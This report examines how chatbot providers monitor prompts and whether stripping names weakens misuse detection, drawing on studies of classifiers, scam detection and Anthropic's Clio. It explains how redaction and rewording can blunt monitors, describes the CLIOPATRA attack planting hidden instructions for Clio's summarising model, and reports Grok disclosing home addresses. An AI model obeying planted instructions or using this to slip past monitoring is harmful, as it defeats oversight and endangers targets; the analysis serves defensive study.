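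Whether a person reviews a prompt can depend on the customer's contract as much as on the prompt's content. By default, Google exempts companies with a negotiated master agreement from human review, but not companies on its standard online terms. A Google employee might therefore see a suspicious prompt from a small firm but not the same prompt from a large one.

Consumer chats can reach more people. Google uses human reviewers, including outside contractors, to improve Gemini's answers as well as to look for violations. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors. This is roughly the reverse of redaction, because it removes the link to the account but leaves the personal details in the prompt. A contractor who received the tenant's original letter wouldn't see whose account it came from, but could read Martin Keele's name, the flat's address and the phone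 number. If the tenant had also redacted the letter, the contractor would see neither the account nor those details.

### What stops when no text is stored

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them. The text still passes through the provider's computers, where classifiers can check it.

Ordinary consumers can't usually get this arrangement. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the Free, Pro and Max plans, and OpenAI offers it only to business customers it has approved. OpenAI makes those customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies, so the company that runs the app takes over part of the monitoring.

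Microsoft's closest equivalent is modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft says it is available to customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, with stricter conditions for some advanced models. The company stops storing these customers' prompts and answers for monitoring, and its employees stop reviewing them. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* explained that human review "is not possible" without stored text.

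Under the current rules, Microsoft can still run AI models over prompts and answers as they come in. If these find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review. It also warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Microsoft thus acknowledges that a privacy measure can weaken monitoring, but it doesn't give a figure, and its warning concerns the loss of stored text and reviewers, not the removal of names from prompts.

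Zero data retention also has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep flagged text for up to two years whatever the customer's arrangement. If a classifier detects possible child abuse in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review. OpenAI can also, with advance notice, withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read text that the classifiers flag.

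On Google's cloud service, a customer has to take several steps to reach zero data retention. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, these include turning off some temporary storage that speeds up answers and avoiding a feature that checks answers against Google Search and stores queries for up to three days. For OpenAI's main models, Google still records operational data such as the length of each request.

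A provider that doesn't keep the text of conversations can't compare this week's prompts with last week's, run an improved classifier over old conversations, or reread a prompt when a customer disputes a flag. It can still count flags if it keeps the classifier results. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently added arrangements in which customers hold safety data in their own storage.

Under zero data retention, the classifiers can check the tenant's whole letter, including Martin Keele's name and the phone number, before the provider discards it. With redaction, the classifiers never receive those details, but the rest of the letter stays in the provider's records. A reviewer could read about the mould a week later and judge whether this was a genuine complaint, but couldn't tell who [NAME_1] was.

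A business customer can combine redaction with zero data retention. If the housing charity does this, its app redacts the letter and the provider processes a version without names. The provider then keeps little more than a classifier result and some technical data, unless something flags the letter.

### What the providers publish about results

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its Transparency Hub. Part of the increase may come from wider counting, since the 2026 page mentions bans for breaking the terms of service or the rules on where Claude is available, while the earlier page mentioned only the usage policy.

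Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken:

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The table combines half-yearly figures from three Anthropic sources. In the latest period, about 0.4% of all bans were overturned. If every banned user had appealed and 10.6% had succeeded, about 1.2 million bans would have been overturned. The real number of mistaken bans is probably between the number actually overturned and 1.2 million, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but many of them won't.

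The child safety figures are more useful for judging redaction, because Anthropic separates them by how it found the material. Of its 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 97% came from matching files to known abuse material or from a classifier that looks for new material. Only 193 were in a category covering grooming, trafficking and imminent risk to a child. Redacting the text of a prompt doesn't alter an uploaded image, so it wouldn't affect most of these reports, but it could affect the few that depend on what somebody wrote.

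OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, which doesn't count banned accounts or appeals. The company publishes separate figures for the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the suspensions category includes warnings, so a large number there wouldn't mean that OpenAI had locked out that many people.

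EU law also requires reporting on the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, according to the European Commission. OpenAI included a section with that heading in its report for 2024 but gave no error rate. It described staff training and said that a new moderation model had scored 42% better on an internal test, which doesn't show how many harmless conversations the model flags. More information may come out soon, because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 and gave OpenAI four months to meet extra obligations, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026).

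In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested what happens when users report a problem themselves. They posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported harmful answers through OpenAI's web form. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This was a small test of one reporting route, and it provides little evidence about the automated checks.

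None of these figures shows what share of misuse the checks catch, because nobody knows how much they miss. Anthropic's ban total also doesn't separate accounts caught because of prompt text from those caught because of a payment detail, a location or a pattern of use. That breakdown would be the simplest evidence of how much monitoring depends on prompt text. Google's and Microsoft's documents on monitoring their business services contain no counts.

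### What monitoring costs ordinary users

The most direct risk to users is that a stranger may read a private conversation. Google tells Gemini users, "Please don’t enter confidential information that you wouldn’t want a reviewer to see". Turning off Keep Activity stops future chats from going to reviewers for product improvement, but Google may still use human reviewers to protect its users and the public.

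Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. A court can also override a provider's normal rules. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that a 2025 court order made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. Governments can also request stored text, and OpenAI received 146 requests for users' content in the first half of 2026.

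A hacker could steal any stored copy of a conversation, and the amount of risk that monitoring adds depends on the service. ChatGPT would keep a consumer's chat history even if OpenAI did no monitoring, so the added risk comes mainly from copies kept after the user deletes a chat. For an API customer, the monitoring log may be the only copy the provider has. Providers also tend to keep flagged conversations longest, and these are likely to include some of the most sensitive ones, about suicide, violence or sex.

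A wrong flag can have several of these consequences at once. Suppose a nurse asks Claude which dose of a common painkiller is fatal, and a classifier flags the question as a threat. Anthropic may keep the conversation for two years, and a reviewer may read it. The company may also use the conversation to improve its models even if the nurse has opted out of training, according to a passage of its privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. If Anthropic bans the account, the nurse can appeal but will not have access to it in the meantime.

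Redaction reduces some of these harms. If the nurse had mentioned a patient, a redaction tool could have kept the patient's name from the reviewer and from anyone who later stole the file. It wouldn't have prevented the flag or the ban, because the prompt would still have contained the question about the dose and come from the nurse's account. The patient benefits more than the nurse, because the patient has no account with the provider and no way to delete the chat.

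## Does redaction make harmful prompts harder to detect?

The nurse's question looked dangerous even though it contained no name. Names seem more important when a user asks for help following or impersonating someone. Even then, a name helps a provider detect misuse only if the provider can learn something from it.

### Which kinds of misuse depend on identity?

The prompts below are invented. The last column shows what the provider would receive if the tool found every name and address.

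| Misuse | Original prompt | After redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking | My ex, Dana Whitlock, has moved and blocked me. Help me work out when she leaves for work so I can be there waiting. | My ex, [NAME_1], has moved and blocked me. Help me work out when she leaves for work so I can be there waiting. |
| Exposing an address | Write a post saying that Dana Whitlock lives at 9 Elm Row and deserves a visit. | Write a post saying that [NAME_1] lives at [ADDRESS_1] and deserves a visit. |
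| Impersonation | Write an e-mail from Priya Nair asking our accounts team for an urgent payment. | Write an e-mail from [NAME_1] asking our accounts team for an urgent payment. |
| Targeted fraud | Write a text to Ellen Marsh, 81, from her grandson Jack, who is in jail and needs £2,000 today. | Write a text to [NAME_1], 81, from her grandson [NAME_2], who is in jail and needs £2,000 today. |
| Malware | Write a program that locks every file on an office network until the owner pays. | No change |
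| Dangerous biology | Explain how to make a flu virus spread more easily between people. | No change |

Stalking, exposing an address, impersonation and targeted fraud all involve a particular person, either as the target or as the person the user pretends to be. The malware and biology requests would be dangerous whoever they affected, and they contain nothing for a redaction tool to remove. Even if the malware request named the office, removing that name would still leave a request for ransomware.

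Redaction removes the woman's name from the stalking prompt but leaves the alarming facts that she has blocked the user and that the user plans to wait for her. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online support for victims of abuse through technology, uses a classifier that relies on similar cues to sort forum posts about stalking by what the writer wants. Its definitions of abuser and victim don't depend on names. A writer who asks how to stalk, harass or manipulate someone counts as an abuser, and one who asks for help coping or staying safe counts as a victim.

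The post about Dana Whitlock's address is harder to judge after redaction. The labels still show that it would publish somebody's address, and "deserves a visit" still sounds like a threat, but [ADDRESS_1] could be a private home or a politician's public office. *Cloaked Classifiers* (Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues, 2024) describes a real post of this kind, which revealed an academic's work e-mail address and phone number to incite harassment. *FNDEX* (2024) presents a detector for posts that expose personal details, which classifies the text before masking those details. A browser tool masks them first, so the provider's classifier receives only the masked text.

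The impersonation prompt would be harmless if Priya Nair typed it herself. A reviewer who could read her name might compare it with the name on the account, but replacing it with [NAME_1] prevents that check. Redaction hinders detection of the fraud prompt less, because the provider probably knows nothing about Ellen Marsh and her name is therefore little help. Her age, the jailed grandson and the urgent need for money all remain in the text.

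Details about the offender may be more useful for detection than details about the victim. Someone writing a fake bank message might ask the chatbot to include a phone number or a link, and a provider could check these against a list of known scams. Rescriber replaces both, so the check would fail. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of web pages for testing detectors of fake sites, keeps phone numbers and e-mail addresses in the fake pages because they may be useful signals, but does not measure how useful they are.

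### When redaction prevents the harm

Some harmful requests still work when a stand-in replaces the name, and others don't. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues draw a similar distinction between card numbers and salaries. A model can draft a threatening letter to [NAME_1] as easily as to Dana Whitlock, and the tool on the user's device will put her name back. But the model can't find out where she lives if it only receives [NAME_1].

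Futurism, a technology news site, gave xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, and Grok returned current home addresses for ten of them. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) lists such disclosures as harm that had already happened. A redaction tool would have made these lookups fail by removing the names. Anyone who wanted an answer would have had to send the provider the real name.

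Identity also matters when an AI agent sends messages for a user. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that is allowed to send a customer only the public version of a price quotation. To judge whether a message is authorised, a safety check needs the user's instructions, the recipient, the content and its source. If the redaction tool uses consistent labels, the check can still find that the agent is writing to [EMAIL_2] when the user specified [EMAIL_1], but it can't establish whether [EMAIL_2] belongs to a colleague or a competitor.

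### Would the chatbot still refuse?

A chatbot can refuse a request because of its wording, even if the request names nobody. A researcher at EPIC, a US privacy group, asked several chatbots, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused, at least at first. The companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

Refusals also vary a good deal between models given the same names. In Futurism's *Action Plan*, Grok suggested when and where to wait for a celebrity outside a hotel, while other leading chatbots resisted the same prompts. All the chatbots received the celebrity's name, so the name can't explain the difference.

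However, a placeholder can hide what kind of person a prompt is about. If someone asks for a cruel poem about [NAME_1], the target could be a prime minister or a classmate. A model that allows political satire but not bullying would have to rely on the rest of the prompt, and might refuse a harmless joke or help a bully.

Age is often the clearest sign that a target is a child, and redaction tools differ in how they treat it. Privacy Filter's list includes dates but not ages, so it would probably remove a date of birth and leave "14-year-old". *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) gives an example of a tool turning "a 54-year-old female" into "a [DATE] female". The same tool would presumably hide that someone was 14. Other words, such as a mention of school, might still reveal that the target is a child, but the model would have less evidence.

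Some refusals depend on a particular name. *Learning to Refuse* (2024) includes standard answers a model can use to decline questions about a specific person. If a provider used this method to protect someone, replacing the person's name with a placeholder would prevent the refusal. This would do little harm if the user asked a factual question, because the model couldn't reveal anything about a person the prompt didn't identify. It would matter more if the user had pasted in facts about the person and wanted help using them.

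Models can also decline a prompt simply because information is missing. *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (Pal, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on puzzles with the names removed. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o pointed out the gaps and gave no answer, while the smaller Mistral 7B made up values for the placeholders and continued. A reply that asks for the missing name may stop a harmful request for the moment, but it isn't a safety refusal and might not alert the provider.

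Nobody appears to have compared how often models refuse the same harmful prompts with and without names. *LLM-Redactor* reports a test of answer quality, in which a judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt over the answer to the redacted one in 78% of 50 cases, but such tests don't measure refusals.

### Scam calls and extremist messages

The closest experiment to a chatbot provider's check concerns phone scams. *One Size Fits All?* (Wang, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four large language models could identify scams in transcripts of real Chinese phone calls. It then repeated the test with names, organisations, places, phone numbers and account details replaced by labels such as [NAME] and [PHONE].

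| Model | Recall, original | Recall, redacted | Precision, original | Precision, redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 94% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 96% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Redaction made little difference to recall. The scores are consistent with a test set of roughly 50 scam calls and 50 ordinary ones, so a change of two percentage points would be a single call. If the test set was that size, the largest change was in Qwen's false-positive rate, which rose from zero to about 12%. Qwen caught every scam in the redacted calls but also wrongly flagged about six ordinary ones.

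Wang and colleagues also replaced each line of the call with a count of each type of personal detail in it, and recall fell to between 6% and 16%. The models had evidently been relying on the conversation itself rather than on how many names and numbers it contained. For the redacted transcripts, the models' explanations cited impersonation, urgency and psychological pressure.

This is encouraging for chatbot monitoring, because Anthropic's classifiers are also language models that read text. But a call transcript includes the caller's demands and the victim's replies, while a scammer's prompt might be one line asking for a friendly text to a grandmother. The data may also be unrepresentative. *Combating Phone Scams with LLM-based Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the earlier project that supplied the calls, lists biased data sets and relatively low recall among the problems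 in this field.

Extremist messages give a similar result. Riabi and colleagues trained a classifier on original messages to rate, on a five-level scale, how strongly a message urges people to act. They then tested it on several redacted versions of 484 English and 526 French messages. The English F1 score was 64.6 on the originals, between 62.6 and 63.4 with personal details deleted or replaced by placeholders, and 65.2 with realistic substitutes. In French, deletion and placeholders changed the score by 0.2 points or less. Scores varied by two to four points between training runs, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

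The researchers left in the names of public figures and most organisations, partly because a language model already has information about them. This makes the test less relevant to a browser tool that removes every name. With such a tool, a message urging people to "do something about" a well-known politician would lose more information than any message in this experiment did.

### Why a medical test found a larger drop

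The clearest loss of recall appears in a study of hospital records. In *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to find pregnant women without stable housing in 539 medical notes. Human reviewers had judged that 223 described a current housing problem and 316 did not. The researchers then ran GPT-4 on two versions of the same notes with identifying details removed or altered. The counts in the table are calculated from their published rates.

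| Version of the notes | Problems found, of 223 | Recall | False alarms, of 316 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 202 | 91% | 41 | 13% |
| Details altered, dates kept | 186 | 83% | 33 | 10% |
| Details and dates altered | 181 | 81% | 29 | 9% |

Removing the details doubled the number of missed problems, from 21 to 42. The software had replaced some towns with the names of medical facilities and, in one case, a jail, which made some women's housing situations look different. It had also shifted dates, which made past problems appear current. False substitutes like these would probably mislead a misuse check more than an obvious gap would. A tool that swaps a real address for an invented one could cause the same kind of mistake.

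The true effect may be smaller than it appears in the table. GPT-4 flagged fewer notes of both kinds after redaction, so part of the drop in recall could come from greater caution in flagging rather than a weaker ability to tell the two kinds apart. The researchers also chose the notes because GPT-4 or another program had flagged the original text, which probably favoured the originals in the comparison. Repeated runs of GPT-4 also gave slightly different results.

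Housing problems still resemble some kinds of misuse more closely than scam calls do, because a reader often has to infer them from small facts about places and times. A reader would have to infer stalking in the same way if a user never mentioned it but asked about one woman's gym, bus stop and working hours. Such details may also matter for self-harm. If someone writes that they plan to end their life on a particular date, a reader who sees only [DATE_1] can tell that they have chosen a day, but not whether it is tomorrow. No comparable before-and-after test seems to exist for self-harm.

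### Which tasks suffer when details disappear?

Pal and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested a wider range of tasks. Redaction hardly affected whether a model could tell a positive film review from a negative one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.8% on the original reviews and 95.5% on the redacted ones. On puzzles about who holds which object after a series of swaps, its score fell from 100% to 4.8%. It scored 93% on the puzzles when the researchers left the names in and removed only places, organisations and dates.

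The number of details removed therefore matters less than whether the task depends on them. Pal and colleagues also replaced every name with the same label, which made it impossible to tell people apart. Rescriber's numbered labels would keep much more of that information. Detecting a threat is probably closer to judging a film review, since tone and intent appear throughout the text, but working out whether [NAME_1] is the sender or the target is closer to solving the puzzle.

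Tests on court records suggest that a classifier can work without many names. Saha and colleagues trained three models to predict from a case's facts whether a court had found a human rights violation. The documents contained an average of 86 personal details each. Redaction lowered the F1 score by at most three points, and labels that showed the type of detail lowered it least. That is a reason for tools to replace an address with [ADDRESS_1] instead of a row of crosses. But judging a long legal document is very different from judging a short prompt, where one missing name may be a large part of the evidence.

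A small effect can also mean that the tool removed very little. In *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026), Presidio barely changed the results of a sentiment test, but it found only 56% of the personal details. A more thorough method found 98%, and accuracy on one set of factual questions was only 26%. A test of how redaction affects monitoring therefore has to report how much the tool removed, because a tool that misses most names would look harmless.

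A provider could recover some of the loss by training its classifiers on redacted text. Pal and colleagues tried this with a small model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Trained on ordinary text, it scored 90.4% on original questions and 83.8% on redacted ones. After training on redacted text, it scored 88.5% on the redacted questions. Retraining didn't help with questions whose answers were names or dates, because redaction had removed that information.

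### When names mislead the classifier

Names can also make classifiers worse. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports that when researchers changed only the name in a sentence, the highest and lowest toxicity scores differed by more than 0.10 on average. The difference was larger in comments about public figures. Hypothetically, a comment might score 0.75 with one name and 0.85 with another. If the threshold for flagging were 0.80, only the second version would be flagged.

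Two comments that differ only in personal details become the same text when placeholders replace those details. *What is in a name?* (2025) proposes anonymisation to remove such differences. It tested embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to compare the meaning of texts, and found that changing people's names made otherwise identical book plots look significantly less alike.

Fairer treatment of names doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms overall. If the comment scored 0.85 with [NAME_1] in it, the classifier would flag both people. Redaction also leaves other sources of bias in place. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) explains that Google's Perspective classifier tended to give higher toxicity scores to comments containing words such as "woman" or "gay". Most tools don't treat these words as personal details, so they would stay in the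 prompt. Both toxicity studies are several years old, and newer classifiers may be less sensitive to names.

### Rewriting removes more than names

Tools that reword a whole prompt could harm monitoring more than placeholders do. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own instructions for anonymising different kinds of text. For medical cases, the instructions tell a model to disguise the writer's style by restructuring sentences and changing words. The paper warns that hiding style and context may remove signals valuable for content moderation, forensic analysis and safety monitoring.

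They didn't test this, but Wang and colleagues' scam experiment supports their concern. When a small model on the user's side summarised each call and left out personal details, the four large models' recall fell to between 72% and 78%, compared with 92% or above with placeholders. The summaries often dropped the small cues that distinguish a complicated scam from a genuine dispute. A tool meant only to protect the writer's privacy could hide a threat in the same way by politely rewording an angry message.

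### A direct test of a provider's monitor

None of these experiments used a chatbot provider's own monitoring system. A test of such a system should include several types of misuse, such as stalking, impersonation, fraud and malware, along with harmless prompts that look similar. For stalking, a harmless prompt could come from a woman asking how to find out whether her former partner has put a tracker in her car.

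A test would need at least three versions of each prompt: the original, one redacted completely by a person, and one redacted by a real browser tool. The completely redacted version would show how much the classifier depends on personal details. The browser tool's version would show what happens in practice, when the tool misses some details. A fourth version, with realistic substitutes for the personal details, would test whether invented names and places cause extra mistakes.

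Comparing recall alone would not be enough, as the hospital notes showed. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that starts flagging fewer prompts loses recall even if it can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The test should therefore set the threshold separately for each version of the prompts, so that the classifier flags the same share of harmless prompts in each, perhaps 0.5%, and then compare recall. This requires many harmless prompts, because at that rate 1,000 would produce only five false alarms from which to set the threshold, while 20,000 would produce 100.

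The provider should also repeat the comparison with its normal threshold, because it receives both redacted and original prompts and may not use a separate threshold for each. If harmless prompts scored higher after redaction, people who redact their prompts would be falsely flagged more often.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) offers a partial model for testing whether redaction affects detection. It compares several monitors on harmful conversations after setting each one to limit false alarms. Detection depended strongly on whether the underlying classifier had been trained for that task, so a result from one provider's classifier might be weak evidence about another's.

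Because each harmful prompt appears in every version, researchers could also see which ones the classifier stopped catching. In a hypothetical test of 500 stalking prompts, the classifier flags 410 both with and without redaction, 40 only without it, 10 only with it, and 40 in neither case. Recall would fall from 90% to 84%, and researchers could read the 50 prompts whose results changed to find out why. Outsiders could run a similar test on refusals, which any user can see, but only the provider can see most of its internal flags.

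### How much overall recall could fall

The effect on monitoring as a whole depends on how many misusers redact their prompts. If a share s of harmful prompts is redacted, overall recall is

(1 − s) × recall on original prompts + s × recall on redacted prompts

Suppose recall is 0.90 on original prompts and 0.60 on redacted ones. These figures are invented, and the drop is much larger than any Wang and colleagues found with placeholders.

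| Share of harmful prompts with redaction | Calculation | Overall recall | Missed, per 1,000 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 × 0.90 | 0.900 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 | 0.885 | 115 |
| 40% | 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60 | 0.780 | 220 |

If 5% of prompts were redacted, even a severe loss of recall on those prompts would be hard to notice in overall recall. The same loss at 40% would cause the provider to miss more than twice as many harmful prompts as before. Misusers could redact more often than ordinary users, since some would do it to avoid detection.

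An overall recall figure could also hide a large drop for one type of misuse. Suppose that stalking makes up 2% of harmful prompts and that redaction lowers recall only for stalking, again from 0.90 to 0.60. If 40% of harmful prompts of every type were redacted, overall recall would fall only from 0.900 to about 0.898. Recall for stalking would fall to 0.78, so the provider would miss 22% of those prompts instead of 10%.

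## Can a provider still connect related activity?

A provider that misses a harmful prompt may still catch its author by comparing it with other prompts. The provider can use account records to link prompts from the same account, but redaction can hide that those prompts all concern one victim, or that several accounts share a target.

### Misuse that looks harmless one request at a time

The 30-day rule for Anthropic's most capable models is meant to expose larger campaigns, such as state espionage and data extortion, as well as repeated jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) similarly justifies comparing requests on the grounds that attackers may probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. Both companies had a motive to stress the point because they were defending the storage or extra processing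 of business customers' text, but their published cases do support it.

One China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps. It advertised the service as fully human but used Claude to write messages as invented people. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude read like ordinary role play, and no single exchange revealed that the users were paying to talk to software.

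Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an even plainer example involving distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic forbids competitors to do this with Claude. A prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable and contains no personal details to redact, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

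### Which evidence linked the accounts

Anthropic traced one of the distillation campaigns to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The accounts shared payment methods and synchronised their requests, and Anthropic used the requests' metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Removing personal details from the prompts would not have removed any of this evidence.

Providers can also use network records to connect accounts. Anthropic used shared infrastructure to link two groups of accounts that monitored Chinese dissidents. In another investigation, two operations had used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's IP address. That is weaker evidence, because many unrelated customers can share an exit point. Registration details can also connect an account to activity elsewhere. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose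 e-mail address had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

Sometimes the accounts have no infrastructure in common, as Anthropic found in an influence operation it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. But the operators shared a platform for running AI agents and followed the same playbook throughout. They also replaced the protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". A redaction tool might have removed the name of the group's leader from the prompts but would have left the slogan and the playbook.

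Redaction can, however, completely remove a shared target. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. It notes that OpenAI's previous threat report described someone associated with Chinese law enforcement targeting Li. Anthropic's investigators also found that a Chinese operation was watching Li's X account. If the operators had redacted Li's name and account name, neither company could have noticed the overlap from the prompts.

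The overlap was a lead but did not prove that the same people were responsible, since several Chinese agencies could have an interest in one well-known dissident. OpenAI had other evidence about these accounts. Their users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and uploaded a report on their own strategy. OpenAI also found the accounts' output posted on X.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts that drafted e-mails to US officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The accounts were active mostly during mainland Chinese business hours and wrote in the simplified characters used on the mainland rather than the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong. A redaction tool would have removed the recipients' names but left both clues.

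Account records can mislead as well. Anthropic investigated one Claude account over a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, and found that the account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Its logins came through the same proxies as a banned account farm, which helped identify the reseller but not the customers. A provider would need the text of the prompts, including any names, to tell the customers apart.

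These cases probably make names look less important than they are. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones, and most of them involve organised groups that leave many traces. A man who opens a second account to ask about his former partner leaves far fewer, and if he uses a new e-mail address and a VPN, her name may be the best link between the two accounts.

Redaction could also make some repeated misuse easier to spot. Singh and Nagdev (2025), in *Part 2*, a guide for businesses that build on Microsoft's Azure service, recommend logging a hash of each prompt, so that the same attack from different users shows up as the same code. Changing one character of a prompt changes its hash completely, so "Write a text to Ellen Marsh from her grandson" and the same request with another grandmother's name would produce different codes. After redaction, both prompts contain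 [NAME_1] in place of the name, and the codes match.

### Finding coordinated misuse from summaries

A provider can find some coordinated misuse without looking at names. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task, and leaves out private information. Software then turns each summary into an embedding and groups summaries with similar meanings. Another model writes a title and a short description for each group, again without private details. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that staff can start from a broad topic such as writing and move to narrower ones.

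For ordinary research, Clio has two more safeguards. It discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final descriptions contained private data. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The 94% figure measures how well Clio sorts topics, and the researchers don't report what share of coordinated misuse it finds.

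In one case, Anthropic's Clio system grouped together requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together, and banned them. Removing personal details from the prompts would have made little difference here, because Clio's summaries leave them out anyway.

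When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. Designated reviewers can then read flagged conversations. Clio's summaries therefore don't need names, but enforcement still requires account identifiers and sometimes stored text.

Clio is also of little use against rare misuse, as the researchers acknowledge, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Three accounts asking about one woman would be a very small pattern, and Clio's summaries would omit the name that connected them.

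Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the many personal details in these documents may have looked like an attempt to target or track somebody. If so, a job seeker who redacted the résumé first might avoid a false flag.

A later paper, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), casts doubt on the privacy of the summaries. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with real conversations from a public collection. In their test, the attacker knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. They submit chats that resemble the patient's, so that Clio groups them together. These chats contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to repeat the medical details. If Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 chats, the attacker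 submits 49, and the patient's chat brings the group to 50.

The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats, and its answers were almost always right. Because it didn't need the patient's name, a browser tool that removes names but leaves symptoms and diseases in the prompt would not have prevented it.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026, it presented a pilot that lets outside researchers use the system for studies. An outside audit for the pilot failed to re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider the risk of outsiders planting chats, which wider access increases. Anthropic told them it was exploring better filters, but they doubt filters will be enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy. They say URANIA, another system for summarising chats, has such a guarantee.

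### Giving each person a consistent token

Suppose Dana Whitlock's former partner asks a chatbot which gyms near her office open early, and a week later, in a new conversation, asks when the first bus leaves her street. Because Rescriber numbers its placeholders separately in each conversation, the provider can see that one account asked both questions, but not that they concern the same woman. If he asks the second question from another account, the provider can't use the placeholder to connect the two.

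A consistent token would solve this problem. It is a code that stays the same whenever a particular name or number appears, but doesn't reveal it. A standard way to make one is a keyed hash:

t = HMAC(k, identifier)

HMAC is a function that combines a secret key with an identifier, such as a name, and returns a token. The same key and identifier always produce the same token, so Dana might become [NAME_7C1E] in two separate conversations. Without the key, nobody can check whether that token stands for her.

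Real tokens would have to be longer than this one, because four characters of this kind allow only 65,536 different tokens. Among 1,000 people, seven or eight pairs would probably share a token by chance, and a misuse check could then mistake two people for one.

What the provider can link depends on who shares the key:

| Who shares the key | What the provider can link | Who can find the token for a given name |
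|---|---|---|
| One device | Mentions of a person in any chat from that device | The device's user |
| One organisation | Mentions of a person by anyone in the organisation | Anyone with access to the organisation's tool |
| Everyone | Mentions of a person by any user | Anyone with the tool, including the provider |

A key stored on one device would connect the former partner's two questions, even if he used a different account for each. But he controls the key, so he could delete it or switch to his phone. A key shared across an organisation would suit an employer or the housing charity. The provider could then notice that several staff had asked about the same client without learning who the client was.

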